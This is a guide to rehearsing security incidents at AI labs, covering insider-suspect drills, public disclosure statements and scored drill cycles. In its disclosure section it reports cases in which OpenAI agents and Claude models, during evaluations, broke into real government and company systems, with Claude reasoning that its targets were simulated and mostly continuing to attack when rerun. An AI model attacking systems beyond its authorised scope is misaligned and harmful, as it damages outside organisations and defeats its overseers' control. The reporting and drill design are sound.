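A lab could rehearse a suspected insider with an exercise that begins on a Tuesday morning, when an alert shows that a research engineer called Maya copied 1,900 internal files to a personal storage account over the weekend. Maya is also on the on-call rota for security incidents. The facilitator prepares three endings, in which she is a thief, an innocent employee or a whistleblower. The evidence in the first two hours is the same in all three, so the group has to choose steps it could defend under any of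 them.

**The first report.** A colleague of Maya's has also noticed something odd and tells her own manager, who is Maya's friend. The manager should know whom to call, and should call nobody else. Whoever takes the report writes down what the colleague saw and when, and keeps the colleague's theory about Maya's motives separate.

**Who is told.** Before reading any evidence, each member of the group says whether they manage Maya, are close to her or have been in a dispute with her. Anyone with such a connection steps aside for a deputy. The group also needs to check who else can see its tickets, calendar entries and shared folders, since Maya's on-call role may let her read them. The lab should have a second reporting route in case the suspect is the head of security or the chief executive, and for the chief executive that route has to lead to the board.

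To preserve the evidence, the forensic engineer copies Maya's work accounts, the transfer logs and the building's door records, and notes who handled each copy. A second engineer checks the copies so that nobody can accuse the first of inventing evidence. Camera footage is urgent because many systems overwrite it after a few weeks. Nobody should ask Maya to delete the files yet, because she could destroy evidence by complying or gain time by lying. Google took this risk when it requested a signed statement of deletion, though the request may have seemed prudent.

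**Removing access.** The group has to choose between removing Maya's access now and watching her for longer. OpenAI's camera recorded some of the main evidence in the complaint, but the arrest came four days after that footage. OpenAI has not said what Alfozan could access during those days. Waiting is easier to justify when the suspect can get into a conference room than when she can get to the weights. A sensible compromise is to remove access to the weights at once and decide about the rest within the hour.

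When the group suspends Maya, it should disable her accounts, building pass and remote connections at the same time, and replace any shared keys she knows. It should also stop her AI agents, which could otherwise keep working with her permissions. Suspending her on full pay is better than dismissing her at this stage because the lab can reverse a suspension. If the executive insists on dismissal, the facilitator can ask whether payroll is ready, because California employers must pay final wages immediately when they dismiss someone. Payroll would then also have to know about the case.

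Two people interview Maya, and the lawyer explains that she represents the company, not Maya. They begin with an open question, such as what the transfer was for, and check the answer against the logs before they accept or reject it. In Google's case, checking the older logs in early December would probably have revealed the earlier uploads three weeks sooner.

Interviewers can also be too quick to presume guilt. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003), students questioned other students about a mock theft. Interviewers who were led to expect guilt asked more questions that presumed it, and they put the most pressure on innocent suspects. If everyone has agreed to be recorded, a facilitator can count the questions that presume guilt in a transcript.

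**Police referral.** The lawyer and the executive decide whether to call the FBI and who will speak to it. After a referral, agents may ask the lab to leave the suspect in place or delay an interview. If the FBI starts directing the lab's searches, a court may treat the employees as government agents and exclude what they find, so the lawyer should review every request. The referral should list facts and leave out guesses about foreign governments. In an inject, an official asks whether Maya is a spy, and the lab should answer that it doesn't know yet.

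Maya's team needs to know that she is on leave, who is taking over her work, and that they should not delete anything related to that work. They don't need to know why she is on leave. In the drill, a teammate replies that everyone already knows it was espionage, and the personnel manager has to answer without confirming or denying it.

Both defendants in the criminal cases are foreign nationals, and a group that has read about them may treat nationality as evidence. Suspending someone because of their national origin would break US employment law. A lab could test for this bias by giving two groups files that differ only in the engineer's name and country of birth, then comparing how quickly they suspend the engineer. With only two groups, the result would be anecdotal, but a large difference would be a good reason to investigate further.

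### If the suspect is innocent

In this ending, Maya's manager asked her in June to set up a backup of the project's files. She gave the job to an AI agent, which ran it under her account and chose the wrong destination. The task record has been available since the first hour, but the group will find it only if someone asks what was running under her account.

The suspect should be innocent in most drills, because thieves are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 5 steal something in a given year. If its monitoring flags 90% of the thieves and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 4.5 thieves and 50 innocent people. A flagged employee therefore has roughly an 8% chance of being a thief, though further evidence can raise that figure a great deal. A group that practises only on guilty suspects will learn to expect guilt.

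The drill should continue after the group discovers its mistake. The facilitator times how long it takes to restore Maya's access, and checks that someone apologises to her in writing, corrects her personnel file and tells everyone who knew about the suspicion that it was unfounded. The scenario then moves forward three months, when Maya comes up for promotion and one of the six, who sits on the committee, has to say whether he should take part. The group fails this version if it has dismissed her, named her to colleagues as a thief or told the police that she stole the files.

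### If the suspect is a whistleblower

In the last ending, the 1,900 files are test results showing that a released model is more dangerous than the lab has admitted. Maya has given them to her lawyer and California's attorney general. Two hours in, the group learns that the executive at the table approved the release.

SB 53 forbids a lab to retaliate against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the lab has broken SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected violations of law. A federal statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer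 solely to report a suspected violation of law.

These protections would not normally cover Maya if she gave the files to a competitor, and a disclosure to a journalist would be much harder to defend. They also would not excuse her for copying model weights unrelated to her report. An afternoon is too short to settle these questions, so the group shouldn't try to.

The lab should instead remove the executive from the case, hand the legal questions to an outside lawyer who had no part in the release, and stop reading any messages between Maya and her own lawyer. It can still limit access to the weights if it has separate evidence of a threat to them. Suspending her is much riskier because, under a California law in force since 2024, courts can presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected complaints. The employer then has to show another reason for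 the punishment.

In the hardest inject, the executive asks the forensic engineer for a list of everyone Maya has emailed this month. He says he needs it to contain the leak, which may be true, but the list would also identify colleagues who helped her raise the concern. The engineer passes if she refuses and reports the request, and the drill shows whether the lawyer backs her up. Someone also has to make sure the safety concern reaches people who can investigate it, since the model is still on sale.

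### Evidence that insider drills work

No published study seems to show that insider drills improve the outcome of real cases. CERT's guidance draws on a large collection of past incidents, which is good evidence of how insiders behave and where organisations miss them, but it doesn't show that organisations which rehearsed did better. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI, Google or xAI had rehearsed anything similar before their own cases.

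Good evidence would be hard to collect. Companies settle many insider cases privately and have little reason to publicise their wrongful suspicions. A researcher who counted only prosecutions would miss most false accusations, one of the two errors the drill is meant to prevent. A lab could count how many of its groups wrongly fire Maya in the innocent version, and whether fewer do so when they repeat the drill with a new suspect. Real cases would probably be too rare to show whether any improvement in drills carries over to them.

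## How should a lab rehearse its public statements?

After most incidents, a lab has to tell outsiders something before it knows what happened, though it can often stay silent in public for weeks if it suspects an employee of wrongdoing. Parts of an early statement may be wrong because the evidence is incomplete. But if the lab waits, the people affected can't protect themselves, and anonymous sources and rivals can describe the incident first. AI companies had both problems in 2026.

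### The Medicare notification

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The portal held aggregate figures, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents tabled in parliament, that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September.

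OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). This is a natural instinct, but the agency urgently needed to know only that strangers could run commands on its server. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. The vulnerability had presumably been open to anyone else who found it during those 29 days.

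The email was fairly good. OpenAI described what its model had done, listed the kinds of harm it had found no evidence of, and offered a briefing. But it sent the email to a public inbox for security tip-offs, where it arrived at 2:42 a.m. and went unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Information Age reports that government staff meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

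Australia was partly at fault for that delay, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both how long OpenAI had taken and how it had delivered the news. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that it should have notified the government sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*).

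### Early accounts of the July incidents

Hugging Face published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after it cut off the intruder. The notice included most of what a first notice needs. The company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, said it had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

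The company also admitted that it didn't know which AI model was behind the attack, but suggested that it could be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own tests. The guesses did little harm, but they show that a list of possibilities can easily leave out the true one.

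A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July, covering about 17,600 recorded actions by the agents, and Hugging Face then had to correct it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, lists the changes. Hugging Face clarified that the agents had spent only about two and a half days of the roughly four-and-a-half-day campaign inside its systems. It also corrected its account of who had set up some outside software the agents used, and softened its wording on whether the stolen datasets contained test answers. The post argues that such changes are a failure only if a company makes them silently. That seems right, since other companies were using these details to decide which logs to search.

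On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible for the break-in. It labelled its findings preliminary, but did not say when the break-in happened or when OpenAI discovered it. Unnamed sources told journalists about the slow detection anyway, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI had also called one of the models "pre-release", and a week later had to explain that it had never planned to release that model.

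AI executives publicly demanded more detail. At a media round table on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions because the investigation was still going on, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Its next update was seven bullet points, released alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI presented a timeline at a security conference in early August and published the full report on 26 August.

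Five weeks is not long for an investigation of that size, but OpenAI could have published a few dates in July, starting with the alert of 19 July, and promised its next update by a particular day.

Despite its gaps, OpenAI's July statement did a lot of good, because it prompted Anthropic to search its old evaluation transcripts. Anthropic found Claude's three break-ins within a day of starting, on 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had said nothing until its August report, they might have stayed unaware for another five weeks.

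Anthropic notified people in the right order, but it revised its explanation of the incidents on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and revised it further in a later assessment.

| Anthropic's account on 30 July | Anthropic's later account |
|---|---|
| Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation | Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it |
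| "Closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | An operational failure, plus two alignment problems: biased reasoning and recklessness |
| The newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, a reason for cautious optimism | When researchers reran the model from points in the same incident, it mostly carried on attacking |

Anthropic now says that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed", and that its wish to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. Haste is a good excuse for missing the fourth incident in the first search, but a weaker one for the explanation of what Claude believed. The affected organisations needed to know what Claude had taken, but nobody outside Anthropic urgently needed that explanation. Anthropic also used it to argue that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's, a comparison that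 could have waited.

The press did not preserve the distinction either. Anthropic had stressed that a misconfiguration gave Claude access to the internet, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment.

Across the three companies, descriptions of what the agents did mostly proved accurate. Explanations of why they did it, and claims to have found every case, were much less reliable. A lab should therefore leave the cause out of its first statement unless readers need it to protect themselves.

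### Experiments on disclosing first

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when you reveal your own bad news before somebody else does. The first experiments were about trials. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle gave mock jurors different versions of a case, in which the damaging evidence was absent, came from the opposing side, or came first from the side it hurt. The evidence did less damage when the side it hurt disclosed it first.

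*Stealing Thunder* (Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, 2005) found that people rated a company as more credible when it broke the news of its own crisis, and that those who found it more credible also thought the crisis less severe. *Crisis Response and Crisis Timing Strategies, Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Claeys and Cauberghe, 2012) varied both who disclosed the crisis and how the company responded. Efforts to repair the company's reputation helped when somebody else had broken the news, but added little when the company had disclosed the crisis itself.

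The advantage of disclosing first has limits. In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams found that it disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them. Arpan and Pompper, in *Stormy Weather* (2003), tested the tactic on people trained as journalists. These participants found spokespeople who disclosed first more credible but were also more interested in the story, so a lab that goes first may get more coverage.

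These studies also use small, artificial situations. Participants typically read about a company they have no stake in and give their ratings minutes later, without seeing five weeks of updates. It is hard to predict from those ratings how many customers a company would lose or what a regulator would decide.

A more serious problem is that these experiments mostly compare two ways for the news to come out, whereas a lab tempted to keep quiet hopes it never will. Suppose disclosure would lower public trust in the lab by 10 points, and exposure by a journalist would lower it by 15. Silence then does less damage to the lab's reputation, on average, whenever the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. So the research doesn't show that honesty is always better for a lab's reputation. The better argument for early disclosure is that other people may be in danger.

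Wording probably matters less than conduct. *Effects of Attributed Responsibility and Response Strategies on Organizational Reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found that an organisation's reputation had a correlation of about −0.54 with how responsible people held it for the crisis, and only about 0.23 with whether its response was the one theory recommends. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived responsibility accounts for about 29% of the variation in reputation, and use of the recommended response for about 5%.

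Apologies don't seem to work better than some other responses to an accident. Coombs and Holladay found in *Comparing Apology to Equivalent Crisis Response Strategies* (2008) that expressions of sympathy and offers of compensation worked about as well. A lab should still apologise when it has harmed people, but an apology won't make up for a month's delay.

The evidence on admitting uncertainty is better. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague wording such as "could be higher or lower" reduced it more. The numbers concerned topics such as unemployment, and people may react differently when the uncertain number is how many of their own messages a thief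 has. Even so, "between 4,000 and 9,000 accounts" is probably better than "some accounts" in a lab's statement.

In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues found that when news outlets corrected false reports, readers' beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. A lab still has to correct its mistaken statements, because people may be relying on them, but it can reduce the number of corrections by claiming less at the start.

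### Six tasks for one scenario

A communications lead, a lawyer, a security engineer and a customer support manager can rehearse a lab's public statements in an afternoon. In the scenario, engineers discover at 9:00 UTC on Tuesday 12 May that anyone on the internet could open a storage folder of users' conversations. They block public access at 10:10.

The first task is to publish a statement by 11:45. The facilitator hands over a page of findings that mixes facts with guesses, such as "probably a contractor's mistake" and "looks like a harmless researcher". A good statement might read:

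> **12 May, 11:45 UTC.** At 9:00 UTC today we found that anyone on the internet could open a storage folder containing conversations from about 6,000 user accounts. We closed it at 10:10. We are sorry this happened. Someone outside the company downloaded files from the folder on 10 May. We don't yet know who, how many files they took or how long the folder was open. We have checked our logs from 9 May onwards and are working through the earlier ones. We are emailing the owners of these accounts. If you have ever pasted a password or key into a conversation, change it now. We will publish another update by 18:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have learned nothing new.

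Both guesses and the phrase "no evidence of misuse" are missing. Readers tend to take that phrase to mean "no misuse", so if the team wants to use it, the facilitator should make them add where they looked.

The second task is to warn affected parties before telling the press. One account belongs to an Australian hospital, and the team has to get somebody there to acknowledge the warning, not just send an email. The hospital then asks the lab to say nothing publicly for two days. The team could reasonably leave out the hospital's name and give it an hour's notice, but the other account owners shouldn't have to wait two days to learn that they need to change their passwords. The lawyer also checks that the wording matches any notice the law requires.

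The lab next sends a message to staff, a few minutes before the public statement. It should contain the same facts as the statement and nothing more sensitive, because somebody will probably forward it. Support staff also need an answer they can give to worried users. The lab can use the message to ask employees to send journalists to the communications team, but it mustn't discourage employees from reporting concerns to the authorities.

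At 12:30 in the drill, a reporter calls with a leaked draft, written at 10:40, that gives the number of accounts as 60,000. That number is too high because the first count included many duplicates. The team should confirm that the draft is real and explain the error. It fails if it calls the draft fake or refuses to discuss it, since either response makes the larger number look correct.

The reporter then asks, "When did anyone at your company first know about this?" The spokesperson will want to say "this morning", but the facilitator has given only the support manager a complaint from 1 May in which a user described finding a stranger's conversation online. The spokesperson passes if she says that engineers confirmed the problem at 9:00, that she doesn't yet know whether anyone had reported it earlier, and that she will find out by a stated time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI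 would have had trouble answering the same question, because one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May.

The last task is the correction. On Wednesday, a researcher sends the lab a file that he downloaded from the folder on 30 April. It is a scanned medical letter that a user had uploaded. The team now has to publish something like this:

> **Correction, 13 May, 13:30 UTC.** Yesterday we said the folder held conversations. It also held files users had uploaded, including at least one medical document. We also now know that someone downloaded a file on 30 April, so the folder was open for at least twelve days. We don't yet know how many accounts had uploaded files in the folder. We are contacting their owners as we identify them. If you uploaded personal documents, we suggest being suspicious of any message that mentions details from them.

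The original statement should stay online below the correction. Its sentence about the download on 10 May is still true, because the team hadn't claimed it was the first. Only the description of the folder's contents was incomplete. If the team had written "only conversations" or "for two days", it would have had more to retract.

Before the drill ends, the facilitator can show both versions to ten employees who know nothing about the scenario and ask whether a user who had uploaded a passport scan should worry. If several say no, the team needs to rewrite the correction.

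## How is a drill built, run, scored and repeated?

Planners can build all the drills described so far, from a stolen key to a public correction, in much the same way. They choose a decision to test, set objectives, write the scenario and its injects, and appoint people to run and observe the drill. Afterwards they hold a review, assign repairs and test them. The fullest guide to these steps is the *HSEEP manual*, which FEMA, the US emergency management agency, wrote for cities and states that rehearse disasters. The manual describes five kinds of planning meeting, but a lab can usually manage with two, one to agree on the objectives and one to check the injects.

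### Choosing a decision and setting objectives

FEMA has planners settle a drill's scope and objectives before they choose a scenario. A lab can start with a decision that somebody might get wrong, such as whether the engineer on call may cancel a stolen cloud key while customers' jobs depend on it.

New rules are worth drilling because nobody has used them yet. Grance and colleagues advise holding exercises at regular intervals and also after an organisation changes its structure or updates a plan. A lab that has just rewritten its rules on who can decide what shouldn't wait for next year's drill to test them.

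The drill should use the same plan and people as a real incident. If a lab assembles a special team for an AI drill, it doesn't test the people who will be on call. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh makes a related point about planning in *Thought for the week* (2026). He argues that a company should add AI incidents to its existing response plan instead of writing a separate one, and should keep the same leaders and way of choosing a commander.

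Objectives need a number and a deadline, because a team can't fail a vague one like "improve coordination". In FEMA's example, city staff should receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it, using the city's own notification system. A lab might require the engineer on call to cancel a stolen key within 40 minutes of the first report, without waiting for the owner of the service that uses it. Two observers can probably measure no more than three or four objectives.

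The objective also determines the type of drill. FEMA recommends a discussion for reviewing a new policy and an operational exercise for testing whether responders can carry it out. For example, a functional exercise shows whether an engineer who sincerely said in a meeting that she would cancel the key does so when a colleague begs her to wait.

### Writing the injects and appointing staff

Before writing injects, planners need to record what happened in the fictional incident, including when the thief found the key, what he opened and what he still has. FEMA calls this record the ground truth. Controllers need it because players always ask questions that nobody anticipated. If two controllers improvise different answers, the team may conclude that there is a second thief and spend an hour looking for him.

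The planners then enter each inject on a timed list with its sender, recipient, channel, message, expected response and the objective it tests. The expected response is the easiest entry to skip but the most useful for scoring, because without it observers tend to decide afterwards that whatever the team did was reasonable.

FEMA also recommends contingency injects, which are spare messages for when players miss a step that the rest of the drill depends on. They keep the drill moving but also help the players, so the score sheet should record each one used.

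Controllers run the drill by delivering the injects and standing in for everyone who isn't taking part, such as the cloud provider. Evaluators record what the players do and when, without helping them. FEMA allows one person to do both jobs when staff are short, but someone who is on the phone acting as a customer will probably miss some of what the players do. The planners normally don't play, because they already know the scenario.

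Players should know their roles before the drill. If half of them have never opened the playbook, the drill will mostly reveal that, which the lab could have learned by asking them.

### An illustrative three-hour drill

The following drill, including its times, scores and costs, is invented for illustration. It is a functional exercise in a replica of the lab's cloud account, with dummy keys and fake customer files. The eight players are an incident commander, the security engineer on call, two infrastructure engineers, a lawyer, a privacy specialist, a communications lead and a customer support manager. Two controllers run the drill, and two evaluators observe it.

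In the ground truth, a contractor published a programming notebook with a cloud key in it. A thief found the key at 11:40, downloaded 212 files at 12:03 and started 40 servers at 12:10, and he still has the key.

The drill starts at 13:00 with a ten-minute briefing. Play runs from 13:10 to 15:30, followed immediately by a half-hour discussion with the players, which FEMA calls a hotwash.

| Time | Inject | Expected decision |
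|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | A stranger emails the lab's public security address about the key in the notebook | One person takes charge of the report and announces it in the incident channel |
| 13:25 | The cloud log shows an unknown machine using the key at 11:52 | The engineer on call cancels the key without asking the service's owner, and a colleague saves the log |
| 13:40 | The service's owner phones and wants the old key to work until a customer's job finishes at 18:00 | The commander refuses and has the job run on a new key |
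| 14:05 | The cloud provider reports 40 new servers in a region that the lab never uses | Engineers copy the servers' disks, shut the servers down and look for accounts that the thief created |
| 14:25 | The log shows that the thief downloaded files belonging to an insurance company | The lawyer notes the time for the reporting deadlines, and customer support phones the insurer |
| 14:55 | A backup job fails because it still uses the old key, and it isn't on the list of services that use that key | Engineers give the job a new key, leave the old one cancelled and search for other unlisted jobs |

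The controllers also have one contingency inject. If the old key still works at 14:10, the cloud provider calls again to report that somebody is using it.

The planners found a fault while building the drill. When they copied the lab's real list of services into the replica, they noticed that the backup job was missing, and they made this the sixth inject.

### The score sheet

The evaluators time four results. As in the earlier key drill, a test machine outside the replica tries the old key every minute.

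| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Target | March result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to an owner | First inject | One named person accepts the incident | 10 min | 9 min |
| Containment | First inject | The old key fails on the test machine | 40 min | 74 min, after a prompt |
| First notice | Fifth inject | Somebody at the insurer confirms the warning | 30 min | 24 min |
| Verified replacement | First inject | Every service works on a new key, and the old key still fails | 130 min | Not reached |

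The lab should set the targets before the drill, or it will be tempted to choose ones it has just met. It should also keep the four results separate, because in a combined score, notifying the customer quickly could make up for leaving the thief's key working.

The 74-minute total is more useful when the evaluators break it down. In March the team took 9 minutes to find an owner, 12 to investigate and 6 to cancel the key. The engineer spent the other 47 minutes waiting for permission to cancel it. She had asked the service's owner, who wanted to keep the key working, and the commander overruled him only after the contingency inject.

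Verified replacement failed for a different reason. The engineers repaired the backup job at 15:12, but two other jobs that were not on the list were still failing when play ended.

### The after-action review

In the hotwash, the players give their own accounts before they have had time to revise them. The controllers and evaluators then compare notes separately. The main review comes later, with logs and a full timeline. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) that reviews be held within one or two weeks of the end of an incident. That deadline seems sensible for drills too.

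Dangerous faults should be fixed before that meeting. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to share lessons from incidents as soon as they find them, often before recovery is complete. If the March drill had shown that a real key still worked after cancellation, somebody should have fixed it that afternoon.

The reviewers' main job is to explain the 47 minutes. The engineer had read a line in the playbook, "coordinate with the service owner", and reasonably took it to mean getting his approval. Reviewers who put the 47 minutes down to timidity would miss this. The Coalition advises them to look for faults in the system rather than someone to blame, partly out of kindness and partly because a different engineer would have read the same line.

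Researchers have tested reviews of this kind more thoroughly than almost any other part of a drill. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Teams and individuals who held a debrief outperformed those who didn't, with an average effect size (*d*) of 0.67. This is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one.

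The 25% improvement that people often quote from this result appears to be a move from the 50th percentile to the 75th, so a lab shouldn't expect debriefs to make its engineers 25% faster.

Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a larger average effect in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief) and Factors That Influence Its Effectiveness*. They pooled 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and estimated a *d* of 0.79. This figure combines several kinds of training outcome, not just performance on the job.

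Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews consistently worked better when they were matched to the individual or the team, and when they used an objective record of what happened, such as a video. A lab can easily do both. For example, the whole team should discuss why nobody overruled the service's owner, while an engineer who typed the wrong command can go over it with one colleague. Both conversations should start from chat logs and screen recordings, because people remember a stressful hour poorly.

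Effects this large are unusual in training research and are a good reason never to skip the review. But they come from comparing people who held a debrief with people who did the same activity without one, usually on a later attempt at a similar task. They don't show that the drill itself was worth running, or that either group would do better in a real incident months later. They also leave out much of what a lab wants from a review. For example, correcting the playbook helps engineers who weren't at the drill, but a test of the participants' performance wouldn't detect that.

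### Repairs and a second run

The March review produced two corrective actions.

- **The permission.** Within two weeks, the head of security would rewrite the playbook so that the engineer on call could cancel any production key alone. A service's owner who objected could complain to the commander afterwards.
- **The list.** Within six weeks, the head of infrastructure would complete the list of services that use each key. He sent a spreadsheet to 15 teams, and all of them filled it in.

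Both owners met their deadlines, whereas after many national exercises nobody made the agreed repairs. A completed repair may still not work, so the lab ran the drill again in June.

The second run had to differ enough that players couldn't pass by remembering the first. The planners chose a different key, customer and on-call engineer, and had the first report arrive through customer support. They kept the four measures and the test machine the same.

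| Part of the containment time | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an owner | 9 min | 14 min |
| Investigating | 12 min | 10 min |
| Waiting for permission | 47 min | 0 min |
| Cancelling the key | 6 min | 5 min |
| **Total** | **74 min** | **29 min** |

The new permission worked. When the service's owner phoned to complain, the June engineer quoted the new rule to him and carried on working, which is what the repair was meant to achieve. The total alone would be weak evidence, because she might have been more confident.

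The list in the spreadsheet was incomplete again. It omitted a monthly billing job, which stopped working, so verified replacement had still not been achieved at 15:30. The employee who had built the job left in 2025, so no team considered it theirs. The head of infrastructure had marked the action as complete in April, after every team had replied.

So the lab now uses a program to build the list from 35 days of cloud logs, which is long enough to include jobs that run once a month. To test the list, an engineer picks five keys at random, has the replica reject them, and checks whether anything not on the list breaks. The test takes an hour and doesn't require another full drill. The lab closes the corrective action only when the test succeeds.

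The other two results are harder to interpret. First notice took 28 minutes in June, still within the target. Finding an owner took five minutes longer than in March and missed its target. The team may have become slower, or it may be harder to get a report through customer support. Varying the drills always makes results harder to compare, but a lab can reduce this problem by repeating one small task identically in every drill.

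### The cost in staff hours

Published figures for the cost of drills are scarce, but a lab can estimate its own.

| Work | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Eight players for 3 hours | 24 | 24 |
| Two controllers and two evaluators for 3.5 hours | 14 | 14 |
| Planning and building the replica | 40 | 14 |
| One-hour review for 12 people, plus 6 hours of writing | 18 | 18 |
| **Total staff hours** | **96** | **70** |

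The first repair took 5 hours and the spreadsheet took 30 (15 teams at 2 hours each), so the two runs and their repairs took 201 staff hours in total, or about $50,000 at $250 an hour. Preparation made up more than 40% of the March cost, which explains why the second run was cheaper.

For comparison, the AI tabletop that CISA led in June 2024 took at least 200 person-hours in the room (50 people for four hours). A small tabletop takes far less time. Six people could discuss the stolen key for 90 minutes, with six hours of preparation, for a total of 15 staff hours. They would probably notice the ambiguous line in the playbook, but they wouldn't find the billing job.

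Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether $50,000 is a good price. If, for example, a serious key theft cost a lab $5 million and happened once every five years, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. The drills would pay for themselves if they reduced that loss by 5%. The studies of debriefing can't show whether a lab would achieve that reduction, though it seems small.

### How often to repeat it

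People lose skills that they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles that tested people after a period without practice. Participants had lost almost nothing less than a day after training (*d* = −0.01), but the loss was very large after more than a year without practice (*d* = −1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, a loss that large means the average person performs worse than about 92% of the newly trained group.

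People also lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depended on accuracy than on those that depended on speed. Handling an incident is mostly mental work, and accuracy matters a lot when someone is choosing which key to cancel, so this skill probably fades faster too.

These results are a strong argument against relying on a single yearly drill, at least for tasks that people never do otherwise. Staff turnover is another argument against it. If 3% of the on-call rota changes each month, about 31% of its members will be new after a year, and none of them will have taken part in the last drill.

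Several short sessions are probably better than one long one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999) pooled 63 studies and found that people who spread out their practice outperformed people who did it all at once, with an average *d* of 0.46. The advantage shrank as tasks became more complex, so spacing is likely to help more with simple steps, such as finding the revocation page, than with handling a complicated incident.

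The case for varying the drills rests on similar research. Schmidt and Bjork, in *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (1992), reviewed experiments in which varied practice made people perform worse during training but better on later tests or new tasks. Most of the experiments used simple movements or word learning. Still, a lab should be suspicious if its drill scores improve every time, since the players may just be learning the drill.

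This research doesn't establish how often to run drills. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined results from very different tasks, and none of these reviews focused on incident responders. The need for practice also depends on how often people use a skill at work. An engineer who handles alerts every week doesn't need a drill to remember how to read a log, but a lawyer may never have sent a breach notice.

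Official advice doesn't settle how often to repeat drills either, though it offers two reasonable rules of thumb. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with different types of scenario, but gives no evidence for that interval. According to Grance and colleagues, US federal agencies had to exercise or test their incident response at least once a year.

A lab could test how long its own staff can go between drills. Suppose 40 engineers learn to cancel a key in January. Half of them, chosen at random, try again in April and the other half in July, and the lab compares their times and mistakes. With 20 people in each group, the lab would reliably detect only a large difference, but only a large one would justify changing the drill schedule.

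Until somebody collects such data, a calendar like this one is a defensible guess:

| Months | Main drill | Short practice |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Three-hour functional exercise on a stolen key | Each engineer on call cancels a dummy key |
| April to June | Second run with a different key | One unannounced page outside office hours |
| July to September | Two-hour tabletop on a suspected insider | Each engineer cancels a dummy key again |
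| October to December | Two-hour tabletop on stolen weights and the first public statement, with executives | A deputy takes over command halfway through a 20-minute drill |

The functional exercises and their repairs take 201 hours. If each tabletop takes 40 hours including preparation, and the short practices take 30 hours in total, the year's drills take 311 staff hours, or roughly a sixth of one full-time job. Planners should replace any drill that no longer exposes faults, and add one whenever the lab changes who can make a given decision or changes an important supplier. Nelson and colleagues also recommend including suppliers in exercises, so the real cloud provider should take part in at least one exercise.

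### Running drills safely

A missile drill in Hawaii in January 2018 led to a false public warning. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations* (2018), a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started the drill unannounced during a shift change. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill". One officer thought the attack was real and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones.

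FEMA advises planners to mark exercise documents and messages clearly. A lab should put the word "EXERCISE" at the start and end of every message, and nothing in the message should contradict that label, even if this makes the drill less realistic. Simulated notices to customers and regulators should go only to the controllers' addresses. The planners should also write a correction in advance, so that someone can send it within a minute if needed.

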